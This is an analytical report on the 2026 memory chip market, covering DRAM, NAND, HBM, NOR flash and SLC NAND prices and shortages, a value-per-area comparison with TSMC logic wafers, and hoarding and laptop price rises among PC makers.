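Adata's experience also points to larger rises. Its chairman, Simon Chen, said in July that memory makers had announced third-quarter increases of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND flash, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). TrendForce considered this broadly in line with its forecast, but the NAND flash increase was more than twice what it had forecast. Module makers may well have faced steeper increases than the average, which includes cloud companies with price ceilings. Adata also holds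 stocks of memory that gain value when prices rise, so it has some incentive to persuade customers to buy early.

Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar provide an independent check on the table's figures. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose to 4.69 times its earlier level and shipments to 1.04 times, so the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The table gives 5.3 times for conventional DRAM. The fall in HBM prices explains at least part of the difference.

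The NAND figures in the table are less reliable. Multiplying them gives a rise of 3 to 3.5 times over the same year, but Choi's figures for revenue and bits shipped imply that the average price per bit rose about 4.4 times. Some of the difference may come from the shift towards data-centre SSDs, which sell for more per bit. The forecast of 5–10% for late 2025 was probably also much too low, since it dates from September 2025, when TrendForce still expected a modest rise in DRAM prices.

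### Spot and retail prices from August to December 2026

In mid-August, spot prices were still rising, but slowly and with little trade. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026), published on 19 August, attributes the low volumes to high prices, which were suppressing demand. DDR4 rose by 0.67% that week, and 512-gigabit NAND flash chips by 0.39%. At that pace, DDR4 would gain about 9% in a quarter and the flash chips about 5%, both less than the contract increases TrendForce expected.

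Memory prices probably did not fall in September, at least for DRAM. Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that in mid-September memory makers were tightening supply to module makers, which buy and sell much of the memory on the spot market.

Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that DRAM prices were rising much more slowly in late October than before, although DRAM makers continued to restrict shipments. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This can hardly refer to their total output, because TrendForce expects DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. More plausibly, it refers to the supply left for module makers and other customers after the leading DRAM makers have met their long-term agreements.

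Shop prices had not started to fall by the end of the year. According to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026), a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 on average in the United States in late November, and the price was still rising. *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) found that the same amount started at about 490 euros in Germany in December, where prices remained at a record level. The American figure is an average and the German one is the lowest price, so they do not show that memory is cheaper in Germany. Spot prices could also have fallen recently without affecting either figure, because a fall would take some weeks to reach the shops.

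### What was unobtainable in September 2026

The table sorts the main products by whether buyers could get them around September 2026. It relies mostly on TrendForce's surveys for the third and fourth quarters. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the most detail on the fourth-quarter survey. The entry for older DRAM also draws on the July issue of TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). eMMC and UFS are the types of NAND storage that phone makers solder onto their circuit boards.

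| Product | Supply around September 2026 | Shortage or high price? |
|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM modules | Makers could not meet demand, even after they offered more small modules | Shortage |
| SSDs for data centres | Customers had already reserved most of the additional supply | Shortage for buyers without a reservation |
| DDR4 for consumer and network devices | Large makers were leaving the market, and Taiwanese makers could not fill the gap | Shortage |
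| DRAM for PCs | Makers delivered the volumes agreed for 2026, but were moving capacity to servers | High price for large PC makers, shortage for some module makers |
| DRAM for phones | Quotas were tight, but phone makers held large stocks | Mostly high price |
| Graphics DRAM | Makers limited output, but demand from PCs was weak | Unclear |
| SSDs for PCs | PC makers had large stocks and resisted further increases | High price |
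| Phone storage (eMMC and UFS) | More plentiful than in the spring | High price |

Server memory modules are the clearest case of a shortage. Cloud companies and server makers asked for more than their suppliers had planned to deliver, because general-purpose processors had become easier to get and each new server needed memory. The suppliers tried to adjust, but a lack of components and of packaging and test capacity limited their deliveries.

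The shortage of phone storage, by contrast, eased within six months. In March, eMMC and UFS had the largest supply gap of any memory product in TrendForce's survey, partly because the same production lines could make more profitable SSDs for data centres. By the third quarter, supply had become relatively plentiful because phone makers were buying less, as in the example of the 700,000 phones, but the price still rose.

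DRAM for phones is harder to classify. Memory makers still gave phone companies tight quotas, which is a sign of shortage. But in August the phone companies held 12 to 14 weeks of stock on average and felt less urgency to agree on a price, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. A company with that much stock does not have to stop production for lack of chips, so the cuts in phone production that autumn had more to do with cost. Some small phone makers may still have run out, since the stock figure is an average.

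PC makers received the volumes in their agreements but kept buying aggressively because they expected less supply in 2027, so some of the demand in September was for memory they did not yet need. Module makers were in a weaker position. Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, said module makers had recently received supply notices from the memory makers. Han expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as the memory makers signed more long-term agreements. A memory maker can deliver everything it promised for 2026 and still turn down a module maker that wants more.

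Acer's chief executive claimed that only high-end parts were still scarce, which fits PC SSDs and phone storage but not DDR4 or the smaller server modules.

Price rises slowed in late 2026, but that is weak evidence that the shortage was ending. TrendForce attributes the slowdown to price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers' difficulty absorbing higher costs. When PC and phone makers buy less, more memory is left for others, but a price ceiling lets cloud companies pay less without giving them a reason to order less. Server modules could therefore remain scarce while their average price rose only slowly.

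## DRAM and advanced processors compared by value per chip area

By September 2026, DRAM had become so expensive that a square millimetre of it could sell for more than a square millimetre of a processor made with the most advanced manufacturing process available. Kurnal, a chip analyst, posted this comparison as a chart on X under the name Kurnal Insights. Shilov (2026) reported it for Tom's Hardware on 22 September in *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*, and Chinese, Korean and German news sites followed within three days.

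Kurnal compared three generations of DRAM with wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors for firms such as Nvidia and AMD. The DRAM generations are 1y, 1z and 1b, from oldest to newest, and the newer ones fit more bits into the same area. Samsung and SK Hynix use 1b for DDR5 and HBM3E, and SK Hynix also uses it for HBM4, according to 新浪网's *AI需求推动DRAM价值飙升* (2026). The older 1z goes mainly into DDR4 and LPDDR5. N3 and N2 are TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes.

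### How the measure works

For DRAM, value per area is the price of a gigabit multiplied by the number of gigabits on a square millimetre. Kurnal assumed a price of $1.50 per gigabit and a density of 0.436 gigabits per square millimetre for 1b, according to 진 (2026), in *AI發 메모리 호황에 D램 가치, TSMC 첨단 공정 추월*. This gives

1.50 × 0.436 = $0.654 per square millimetre.

For logic, it is the price of a wafer divided by the wafer's area. A 300 mm wafer has a radius of 150 mm and therefore an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimetres. Kurnal put the price of an N2 wafer at $30,000, which gives

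30,000 ÷ 70,700 = $0.424 per square millimetre.

The table shows all five results. The last column multiplies the DRAM values by the area of a whole wafer.

| Silicon | Assumed price | Gigabits per mm² | Value per mm² | Value per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 1b | $1.50 per gigabit | 0.436 | $0.654 | $46,200 |
| TSMC N2 | $30,000 per wafer | – | $0.424 | $30,000 |
| DRAM, 1z | $1.50 per gigabit | 0.273 | $0.410 | $28,900 |
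| DRAM, 1y | $1.50 per gigabit | 0.219 | $0.329 | $23,200 |
| TSMC N3 | $20,000 per wafer | – | $0.283 | $20,000 |

Only 1b comes out ahead of N2, by 54%, but even 1y is ahead of N3.

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, which vary by customer and order size. TrendForce also reports about $30,000 for N2. Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* gives $18,000 for N3, which would put DRAM slightly further ahead. TSMC may raise its prices by 3–6% in January 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *디지타임스 "TSMC, 내년 웨이퍼 가격 3~6% 인상"*. A 6% rise would bring N2 to only $0.45 per square millimetre.

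### Price and density

A year earlier, logic was still worth more per unit of chip area than DRAM. According to Valyu's overview of the DRAM industry, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $6.84 on average in September 2025, or $0.43 per gigabit. At that price, 1b DRAM was worth $0.19 per square millimetre, a third less than N3 and less than half as much as N2.

DRAM normally sells for less per unit of chip area than advanced logic because it costs less to manufacture and because one company's DDR5 can usually replace another's. When supply is plentiful, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. Makers that fit more bits on a wafer tend to sell each bit for less, so higher density does not change this much. TSMC has few rivals at N2 and N3, and its customers cannot quickly move a design to another factory, so it can charge more for each new process.

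On 21 September 2026, the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $24.80, or $1.55 per gigabit, 3.6 times the price a year earlier. The density of 1b DRAM had not changed, so the reversal in value per chip area came entirely from the higher price.

Newer processes fit more bits on a wafer, but progress is slow. DRAM density used to double every 18 months but has only doubled in the last decade, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its figures for Micron's newest process, 1-gamma, imply about 0.57 gigabits per square millimetre. At the September 2025 price, that process would have produced DRAM worth $0.25 per square millimetre, less than N3. To match N2 at that price, DRAM would have needed more than twice the density of 1b.

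The two DDR5 prices may be for different grades of chip. The 2026 price is for eTT chips, which have gone through less testing and usually sell for less, while Valyu does not specify a grade. If the 2025 price was for fully tested chips, the increase for the same grade was larger. Valyu also gives a price of $24.83 for 19 November 2025, which would have put 1b ahead of N2 ten months before Kurnal's chart.

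### Spot and contract prices

Kurnal's $1.50 is close to the spot price, but the memory makers sell most of their output under contracts. Contract prices are confidential, so the price for September 2026 has to be estimated. TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e* gives $0.65 per gigabit for DDR5 in late 2025. Applying the midpoints of TrendForce's price increases for the next three quarters gives

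0.65 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 = $2.36 per gigabit.

This figure is rough because the $0.65 may not be an average for the whole quarter and cloud companies with price ceilings pay less. But it is plausible, since the contract price of DDR4 had already reached $2.50 per gigabit in May.

| Price of DDR5 | Per gigabit | Value of 1b DRAM per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Spot, September 2025 | $0.43 | $0.19 |
| Contract, late 2025 | $0.65 | $0.28 |
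| Kurnal's assumption | $1.50 | $0.65 |
| Spot, 21 September 2026 | $1.55 | $0.68 |
| Contract, third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $2.36 | $1.03 |

At contract prices, 1b DRAM only matched N3's value per chip area in late 2025, but by September 2026 it was probably worth more than twice as much as N2. 진 also reports that DRAM makers' lead over TSMC may be larger than the chart shows, because contract prices have been strong.

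### Yield and the price of a finished processor

Kurnal divided revenue by the area of the whole wafer, but some of that area is always lost at the round edge, in the cuts between chips and to defects. If 80% of a 1b wafer ends up in chips the maker can sell, revenue falls from $0.65 to $0.52 per square millimetre of wafer. TSMC's revenue from N2 stays at $0.42, because its customers normally pay for the whole wafer and bear the losses. At $1.50 per gigabit, 1b DRAM earns more per square millimetre than N2 as long as at least 65% of the wafer is usable.

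Buyers pay a memory maker only for working chips, so unused wafer area and defective chips add to their costs only for logic. An N2 wafer has room for about 64 very large processor chips of 800 square millimetres, which cover 72% of its area. If one in ten is defective, the working silicon costs the customer $0.65 per square millimetre, the same as 1b DRAM at Kurnal's price.

The chart compares what a memory maker could get for its DRAM chips with what Nvidia or AMD pays TSMC to process a logic wafer. It does not show that memory costs more than finished processors, although the headline in Tom's Hardware suggests it does. Silva points out in *New DRAM value‑per‑area chart draws attention amid rising memory prices* that Tom's Hardware itself warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, a hypothetical laptop processor that contains 150 square millimetres of N3 silicon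 and sells for $300 would bring in $2 per square millimetre, three times the figure for 1b DRAM, but that price also has to cover design, packaging and the processor company's profit.

Logic silicon is a small part of even the component costs of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it made up 13–14% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips in 2024 and 2025, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63%.

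### Revenue and profit

Value per area measures revenue, so it leaves out manufacturing costs. Schräer (2026) therefore warns in *DRAM-Silizium wird wertvoller als moderne Compute-Chips* against reading the chart as a comparison of profits. But the memory makers' results suggest that DRAM would also be ahead on profit.

SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. If the same margin applied to 1b DRAM at Kurnal's price, the profit would be $0.52 per square millimetre. That is more than the price of N2 silicon, so DRAM would earn more per square millimetre even if TSMC had no costs. This is only a rough check, because SK Hynix's margin is an average over HBM, conventional DRAM and NAND flash, but Micron's gross margin, which excludes research and administration costs, was also very high,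 at 87%, according to Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*.

TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together earn $1.6 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, on revenue of $2 trillion. It attributes the higher revenue forecast entirely to pricing power, while the cost per bit continues to fall.

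### The choice between HBM and conventional DRAM

Memory makers cannot make advanced processors in their DRAM factories, so the comparison with TSMC has little effect on what they produce. But they can choose between HBM and DDR5. A gigabit of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabit of DDR5 (the trade ratio), so it has to sell for three to four times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

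In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per gigabit as DDR5, according to TrendForce. At a trade ratio of 3, meaning that a wafer yields a third as many gigabits of HBM as of DDR5, a wafer of HBM brought in at least a third more revenue. Then DDR5 prices rose. With DDR5 at $0.65 per gigabit, HBM had to sell for at least $1.95 per gigabit to match DDR5's revenue per wafer, and with DDR5 at $1.50, it had to sell for $4.50. HBM4 cost $2.05 per gigabit or somewhat more in 2026, according to 장 (2026), in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*.

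In October 2025 TrendForce correctly predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in the first quarter of 2026. It later used chip sizes, yields and prices to calculate that HBM had fallen behind 64-gigabyte server modules in revenue per wafer that quarter, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. TrendForce's *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, said in March that margins were higher on the company's other products than on HBM. In the second quarter TechInsights found that HBM sold for nearly the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, although it cost about three times as much to make.

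Suppose DDR5 and HBM both sell for $2.05 per gigabit, and DDR5 costs $0.30 per gigabit to make and HBM $0.90. The maker earns a profit of $1.75 per gigabit on DDR5, an 85% margin, and $1.15 on HBM, a 56% margin. Because HBM uses three times the area per gigabit, a wafer of DDR5 earns 4.6 times as much profit as a wafer of HBM.

TrendForce still expects HBM to take a larger share of DRAM wafers in 2027, even though a difference of this size might lead makers to move many wafers from HBM to DDR5. There were some signs of such a shift. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported in December 2025 that suppliers were reallocating capacity because DDR5 had become about as profitable as HBM, and Wccftech reported in June 2026 that SK Hynix planned to give priority to DDR5.

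One reason is probably that DDR5 is so profitable partly because HBM takes up so many wafers. If the three big makers moved all their HBM wafers to conventional DRAM, they would produce nearly 30% more of it, and the price would fall, perhaps sharply. A single maker could gain by moving a few wafers, but if all three moved many, the lower price would remove much of the profit that made the move attractive.

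Memory makers can also use the high price of DDR5 to charge more for HBM, because HBM customers have to match what the makers could have earned by producing DDR5 instead. DRAMeXchange's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) described HBM3E prices rising as the makers' capacity became tighter. Strong demand for HBM also supports higher prices. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*.

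TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. The table shows the revenue per square millimetre of wafer that these prices would produce, calculated by multiplying the price by the density of 1b DRAM and dividing by the trade ratio.

| HBM4 price per gigabit | Revenue per mm² at a trade ratio of 3 | Revenue per mm² at a trade ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.05 (2026) | $0.30 | $0.22 |
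| $3.00 (2027, low) | $0.44 | $0.33 |
| $5.50 (2027, high) | $0.80 | $0.60 |

DDR5 brings in $0.65 at Kurnal's price and about $1.03 at the estimated contract price. HBM4 would therefore overtake DDR5 only near the top of the forecast range, and only if makers sold DDR5 for much less than the estimated contract price. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, seems to expect something similar. He said in October that the company had agreed on 2027 prices and volumes with its main HBM customers, and that the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM would narrow significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

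The higher HBM prices for 2027 make it less likely that high DDR5 prices will draw wafers back from HBM, as phone and PC makers might have hoped. SK Hynix has already promised its HBM customers their volumes for the year.

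## Shortages of older memory types: NOR flash and SLC NAND

AI accelerators keep their data in HBM and use little NOR flash or single-bit (SLC) NAND, yet both were scarce by September 2026. *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a "severe undersupply" that threatened everyday electronics. NOR flash is a very small part of the memory market. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecasts memory sales of $706 billion for the year, 99% of it from DRAM and NAND flash, which leaves roughly $7 billion for NOR flash and all other memory.

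### How the older types work

NOR and NAND flash differ mainly in their wiring. In NOR flash, each cell has its own connection to a data line, so a processor can fetch any byte in about a tenth of a microsecond. In NAND flash, dozens of cells form a chain and share one connection. This saves space and makes each bit much cheaper, but the chip must read a whole page of several kilobytes at once, which takes tens of microseconds. According to Blocks & Files (2026), NOR flash also works at higher temperatures than NAND but is slower to write.

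An SLC cell stores one bit, so it needs only two levels of charge. MLC (multi-level cell) NAND stores two bits per cell and needs four levels, and the three-bit cells (TLC) in many SSDs need eight. Each erasure slightly damages the cell's insulation, and this damage causes read errors sooner in cells with more levels. SLC NAND survives 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Niche demand, MLC migration to drive SLC NAND prices up to 170%* (2026). MLC typically survives 3,000 to 10,000. A machine that rewrote its whole memory ten times a day would wear out SLC NAND in about 27 years and MLC in less than three.

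| Type | Typical use | Main industries |
|---|---|---|
| NOR flash | Start-up code and other built-in software | Cars, network equipment, industrial control, satellites, servers |
| SLC NAND | Operating systems, data that changes constantly | Network switches, robots, medical imaging, aerospace |
| MLC NAND | Larger programs and records | Industrial control, cars, medical devices, network equipment |

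### Why devices cannot easily switch

A router's processor needs its start-up code before it can set up the DRAM, so it runs the code directly from the NOR chip, a method called execute-in-place. With NAND flash, the processor would first have to copy the code into other memory and correct any errors. Many processors have a small built-in program for this, but a manufacturer switching to NAND would still have to change the circuit board, adapt the start-up code and retest the device.

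Switching to another company's NOR chip is easier, but can still take a long time for a car or medical device. AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard for testing chips, includes running 231 samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The company that builds the chip into a brake or camera unit then has to test the whole unit. Some industrial controllers stay on sale for 15 years, and the manufacturer may sell too few of an old model to justify the cost of new tests. TrendForce's *MLC Supply Cliff* (2026) gives validation barriers like these as the reason car and industrial buyers still depend on MLC NAND.

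A higher price does little to reduce demand for a cheap part. Suppose a $60 router contains a NOR chip that costs 50 cents. If the chip's price quadruples, the router costs $1.50 more to make, but without the chip the factory cannot ship the router.

### The large makers' withdrawal

Samsung, once the largest supplier of MLC NAND, announced in March 2025 that it would stop making the chips and ship the last of them in June 2026, according to TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026). Kioxia, SK Hynix and Micron limited their production mainly to existing customers. In the same January release, TrendForce forecast that the world's capacity for MLC NAND would be 41.7% lower in 2026 than in 2025. Samsung was still producing in early 2026, so the loss by the end of the year was probably larger.

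Samsung's last factory line for 2D NAND, the older kind with a single layer of cells, could process 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce. TrendForce also cites a February 2026 report in The Elec, a Korean trade publication, that Samsung might close the line as early as March and convert it to help produce its newest DRAM.

Kioxia is leaving the 2D NAND market more slowly. It planned to take final orders until the end of September 2026, finish shipping in December 2028 and exit in 2029, TrendForce reports. The module maker Transcend had already placed a final order with Samsung and SanDisk in 2025, which covered its needs until the end of 2026, according to Borecraft. Such orders worsen the shortage because customers have to buy several years' supply at once.

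### From MLC to SLC NAND and NOR flash

According to Evertiq, some MLC users began switching to 4- and 8-gigabit SLC chips, which increased demand in a market that was already short. TrendForce's *Contract Prices Surged More Than 100% in 1H26* (2026) reports that several large makers had also been withdrawing from small-capacity SLC NAND.

Other MLC users turned to Macronix, a Taiwanese company that makes both NOR and NAND flash. It moved capacity from NOR flash to MLC NAND, and later to eMMC storage. In the third quarter of 2026, its NAND revenue was 768% higher than a year earlier and overtook its NOR revenue, according to *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR* (黃, 2026). Macronix's gross margin rose from 13.5% to 70.5% over the same period.

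NOR buyers paid for this shift. Macronix's index of the NOR capacity it shipped fell by about 12% in the third quarter, but its NOR revenue rose by 21%, 黃 reports. If the index counts bits, the average price per bit rose by a factor of

1.21 ÷ 0.88 = 1.375,

or nearly 38% in three months. Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, said that shipments fell because the company had moved capacity to NAND, and that demand for NOR flash had not weakened.

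### Demand from AI servers

AI servers also need NOR flash. TrendForce estimates that an AI server uses three to five times as much of it as an ordinary server (蘇, 2026, *NOR Flash缺貨延燒！高容量價格恐再漲110% 最大推手是它們*). This is partly because AI servers contain many retimers, chips that restore fast signals as they weaken along a connection. Each retimer loads its software from its own NOR chip.

Winbond's president said in August that a rack of AI servers may contain 500 to 600 NOR chips, according to TrendForce's *Winbond Says Customers Seek LTAs Through 2030* (2026). The capacity of each chip is also growing, from 64 megabits to as much as 2 gigabits. A rack with 550 chips of 512 megabits each would use as much NOR capacity as 4,400 devices with one 64-megabit chip each. Winbond may benefit more than most, since its NOR flash has reportedly entered Nvidia's supply chain for the Vera Rubin platform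 (Han, 2026, *Winbond NOR flash reportedly enters Nvidia supply chain*).

Macronix gives data centres priority for some of its NOR capacity, but it does not seem to have cut supplies to industrial buyers. 黃 reports that its NOR revenue from industrial, medical and aerospace customers rose by 48% in the third quarter. If their prices rose by the average amount, these customers received about 8% more capacity than in the second quarter, while Macronix's total shipments fell. In that case, buyers in other industries must have received considerably less.

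AI has had less direct effect on SLC NAND. In June, TrendForce described demand growth for most SLC products as relatively modest and attributed the expected price rises to shrinking supply. A month later, it described a rapidly widening gap between supply and demand and raised its price forecast sharply. It cited growing use in data centres, cars and AI equipment, as well as demand from customers who could no longer get MLC NAND.

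### Prices and availability around September 2026

Prices began rising in late 2025. In November, Macronix was reportedly preparing to raise NOR prices by 30% for the following quarter, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge* (2025). The table shows TrendForce's estimates and forecasts for contract prices in 2026. The first-half figure for NOR flash is an average across all chip sizes, and prices for larger chips rose more.

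| Type | Rise in the first half | Second half, forecast in June | Second half, later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR flash, 256 megabits and above | 100–120% | 60–65% or more | 90–110% (September) |
| NOR flash, 128 megabits and below | 100–120% | Slower rises, some prices stable | 10–20% in the fourth quarter alone (September) |
| SLC NAND | 130–150% | 70–75% | 120–170% (July) |
| MLC NAND | Record prices | – | Levelling off (July) |

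Using the midpoints, large NOR chips would cost 2.1 × 2 = 4.2 times as much at the end of 2026 as at the start, about the same increase as for conventional DRAM. For SLC NAND, the same calculation gives 2.4 × 2.45 = 5.9 times. That may be too high, because TrendForce compares the second half of the year with the first, possibly using average prices for each. *Niche demand drives SLC NAND prices up nearly tenfold* (Han, 2026) gives a much larger rise, probably because it measures from a low point before 2026 or covers only certain chips.

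MLC prices rose earlier. Spot prices had reportedly tripled since late 2025 by the time Samsung was preparing its last shipments, according to EMSNow's *MLC NAND Spot Prices Reportedly Triple Since Late 2025*. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026) found that by the end of July, buyers had reached the limit of what they could afford and prices were rising more slowly. SLC prices were still rising sharply. MLC chips usually hold several gigabytes and make up more of a device's cost than a small NOR chip does, so their buyers have more reason to look for alternatives.

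Some evidence also points to a real shortage. According to TrendForce, NOR flash was among the first memory products for which suppliers lengthened lead times and rationed deliveries. Winbond, the largest NOR maker, was running at full capacity in August. Its NOR flash and SLC NAND were fully booked through 2027, according to Borecraft's *Winbond’s specialty memory lines are sold out into 2027*, and some customers had begun to negotiate supply for 2029 and 2030.

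GigaDevice, a Chinese company and the second-largest NOR maker, had moved some production to contract manufacturers abroad. The move limited its output in the first half of 2026, but supply was recovering in the second half, 蘇 reports. In July, Giantec, a smaller Chinese supplier, raised all its NOR prices by 25%, including for chips that customers had ordered but not yet received, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese NOR Flash supplier Giantec raises prices 25%* (2026).

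Some of the demand may be temporary. Industrial, car and network companies were rebuilding their chip stocks in the second quarter, which led to what TrendForce calls a wave of precautionary purchasing. Once they have enough, they will order less, even if they use as many as before.

### What would relieve these markets

The large DRAM makers have strong reasons to build more capacity, and if AI companies ordered less HBM, the DRAM makers could use those wafers for other DRAM. Neither change would help a factory that needs MLC or SLC NAND very much. Samsung has given up its MLC business, and in July Evertiq reported that none of the major SLC suppliers planned to add capacity in the near term and that they were instead trying to get more chips from each wafer.

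Additional NOR supply has to come mainly from smaller makers. According to Blocks & Files, Winbond was aiming in February to raise its NOR production capacity by 30–40% over the year. 蘇 reports that most of Winbond's growth in bits comes from finer manufacturing processes, with few extra wafers. TrendForce warns that new output cannot reach the market immediately, because makers must first improve yields and customers must test the chips and design them into their products.

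Macronix is spending NT$37.8 billion (about $1.2 billion) on new capacity, mainly for NAND flash and eMMC. 黃 reports that it expects the first part to start production in the second half of 2027 and the rest to contribute from 2028, because equipment takes a long time to arrive. Macronix does not plan to expand its total NOR capacity. In February, it also expected its NAND work to cause a two-year delay to its 3D NOR chips, which stack cells to store more data.

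Small NOR chips for consumer devices should become easier to get first, because Chinese makers are adding capacity for them. Carmakers would benefit less, since they often need larger chips and have to approve a new supplier before buying from it. But if data centres bought fewer AI servers, Macronix and Winbond could quickly offer more large NOR chips to other customers.

Mainstream NAND flash could help some MLC and SLC users. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) forecasts that its supply will ease in the second half of 2027. Manufacturers could design new equipment around improved TLC chips, or store only one bit per cell in TLC chips, which then last much longer but lose two thirds of their capacity. TrendForce said in January that wider use of TLC, or a general downturn in NAND flash, could push MLC prices down. Switching to TLC would help makers of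 new equipment sooner than makers of older machines, who would have to redesign and requalify a product they may be about to discontinue.

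## Panic buying by PC builders and the rise in laptop prices

Panic buying means buying memory earlier or in larger amounts than production requires, for fear that prices will rise or supplies will run out. Double ordering means ordering more than needed, often from several suppliers, because the buyer expects each to deliver only part of the order. Panic buying leaves fewer chips on the market, while many duplicate orders never become purchases. PC makers bought ahead from late 2025, and by January 2026 memory makers were also checking for inflated orders.

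### How extra orders deepen a shortage

Suppose PC makers together need a million memory modules a month, but suppliers have only 800,000 and divide them in proportion to orders. Each PC maker gets 80% of what it ordered. One that needs 100,000 modules may order 125,000 next time, hoping to receive 100,000. If all the others increase their orders by the same proportion, it still gets only 80,000, and they may all inflate their orders again.

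| | Accurate orders | Orders inflated once | Orders inflated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules needed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Modules ordered | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,562,500 |
| Modules delivered | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Share of orders filled | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| Unfilled orders | 200,000 | 450,000 | 762,500 |

The real gap is still 200,000 modules, but a supplier that mistakes orders for demand sees a gap nearly four times as large. If supply then rises to a million modules, the PC makers have all they need and cancel their orders for the other 562,500. A supplier that built a factory to fill those orders has no buyers for the factory's output.

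Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron tried to prevent hoarding by asking customers to disclose their end customers and how much those customers had ordered, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). These disclosures make it harder to place the same order twice. The requests also show that the memory makers suspected hoarding, though not how much of it they found.

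A stockpile adds to demand only while it is growing. A PC maker that raises its stock from four weeks' supply to eight over a 13-week quarter buys 17 weeks' worth of memory, 31% more than it uses. Once it reaches eight weeks' supply, it goes back to buying what it uses, and when it runs the stock down, it buys less than it uses.

### Who bought ahead

Lenovo, the largest PC maker, had begun stockpiling memory by late November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Asus, MSI, other manufacturers panic-buying RAM stocks* cites a DigiTimes report that several other companies were rushing to stock up. Asus had about two months' supply of memory, including memory already in finished products. According to TechSpot, Acer's Jason Chen said that PC makers were stocking up for coming quarters to secure lower prices, which made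 demand harder to judge.

In *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026), published on 4 September, TrendForce reported that laptop brands were still buying components early as DRAM and SSD prices kept rising, and expected them to continue. The brands still had some cheaper stock, but it was gradually running out. TrendForce names no companies and gives no stock levels, and Asus's figure of two months of stock, from the previous autumn, is too old to use as an estimate.

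Distributors and shops had also stocked up, mainly on finished PCs. According to IDC, they were already concerned in July about how many expensive machines they held, and by October they worried that they had too many to sell at prices that put customers off.

Old stock can also make memory look more plentiful than it is. In June, a regional manager at the memory brand Lexar attributed discounts on RAM to distributors clearing old stock or bringing in products from other regions (Morales, 2026, *Lexar regional manager says that RAM prices are expected to double*). By September, module makers had less chance to build up stocks because memory makers were limiting their supply.

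### Which laptop makers raised prices

Dell was among the first PC makers to raise prices. Malay Mail (2025) reported increases of 15–20% from mid-December 2025, while PC Gamer's *Acer and Asus will also pass on surging memory costs* gives a figure of up to 30% from 17 December. The higher figure may apply only to certain models. Apple waited longer, but by mid-2026 it had raised the prices of several Macs and iPads, according to HotHardware's *Lenovo Forecasts Sky-High PC Memory Costs Lasting Until 2030*.

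In late September, the German laptop maker Schenker raised the prices of its XMG laptops (Morales, 2026, *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*). The company was paying about six times as much for laptop DDR5 as a year earlier. Other components had also become more expensive (TechRadar, *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'*). In November, Framework, which makes repairable laptops, raised some of its DDR5 prices (Pritchard, 2026, *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*).

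| Company | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Increases of 15–20%, or up to 30% by another report | Mid-December 2025 |
| Lenovo | All existing price quotations expired | 1 January 2026 |
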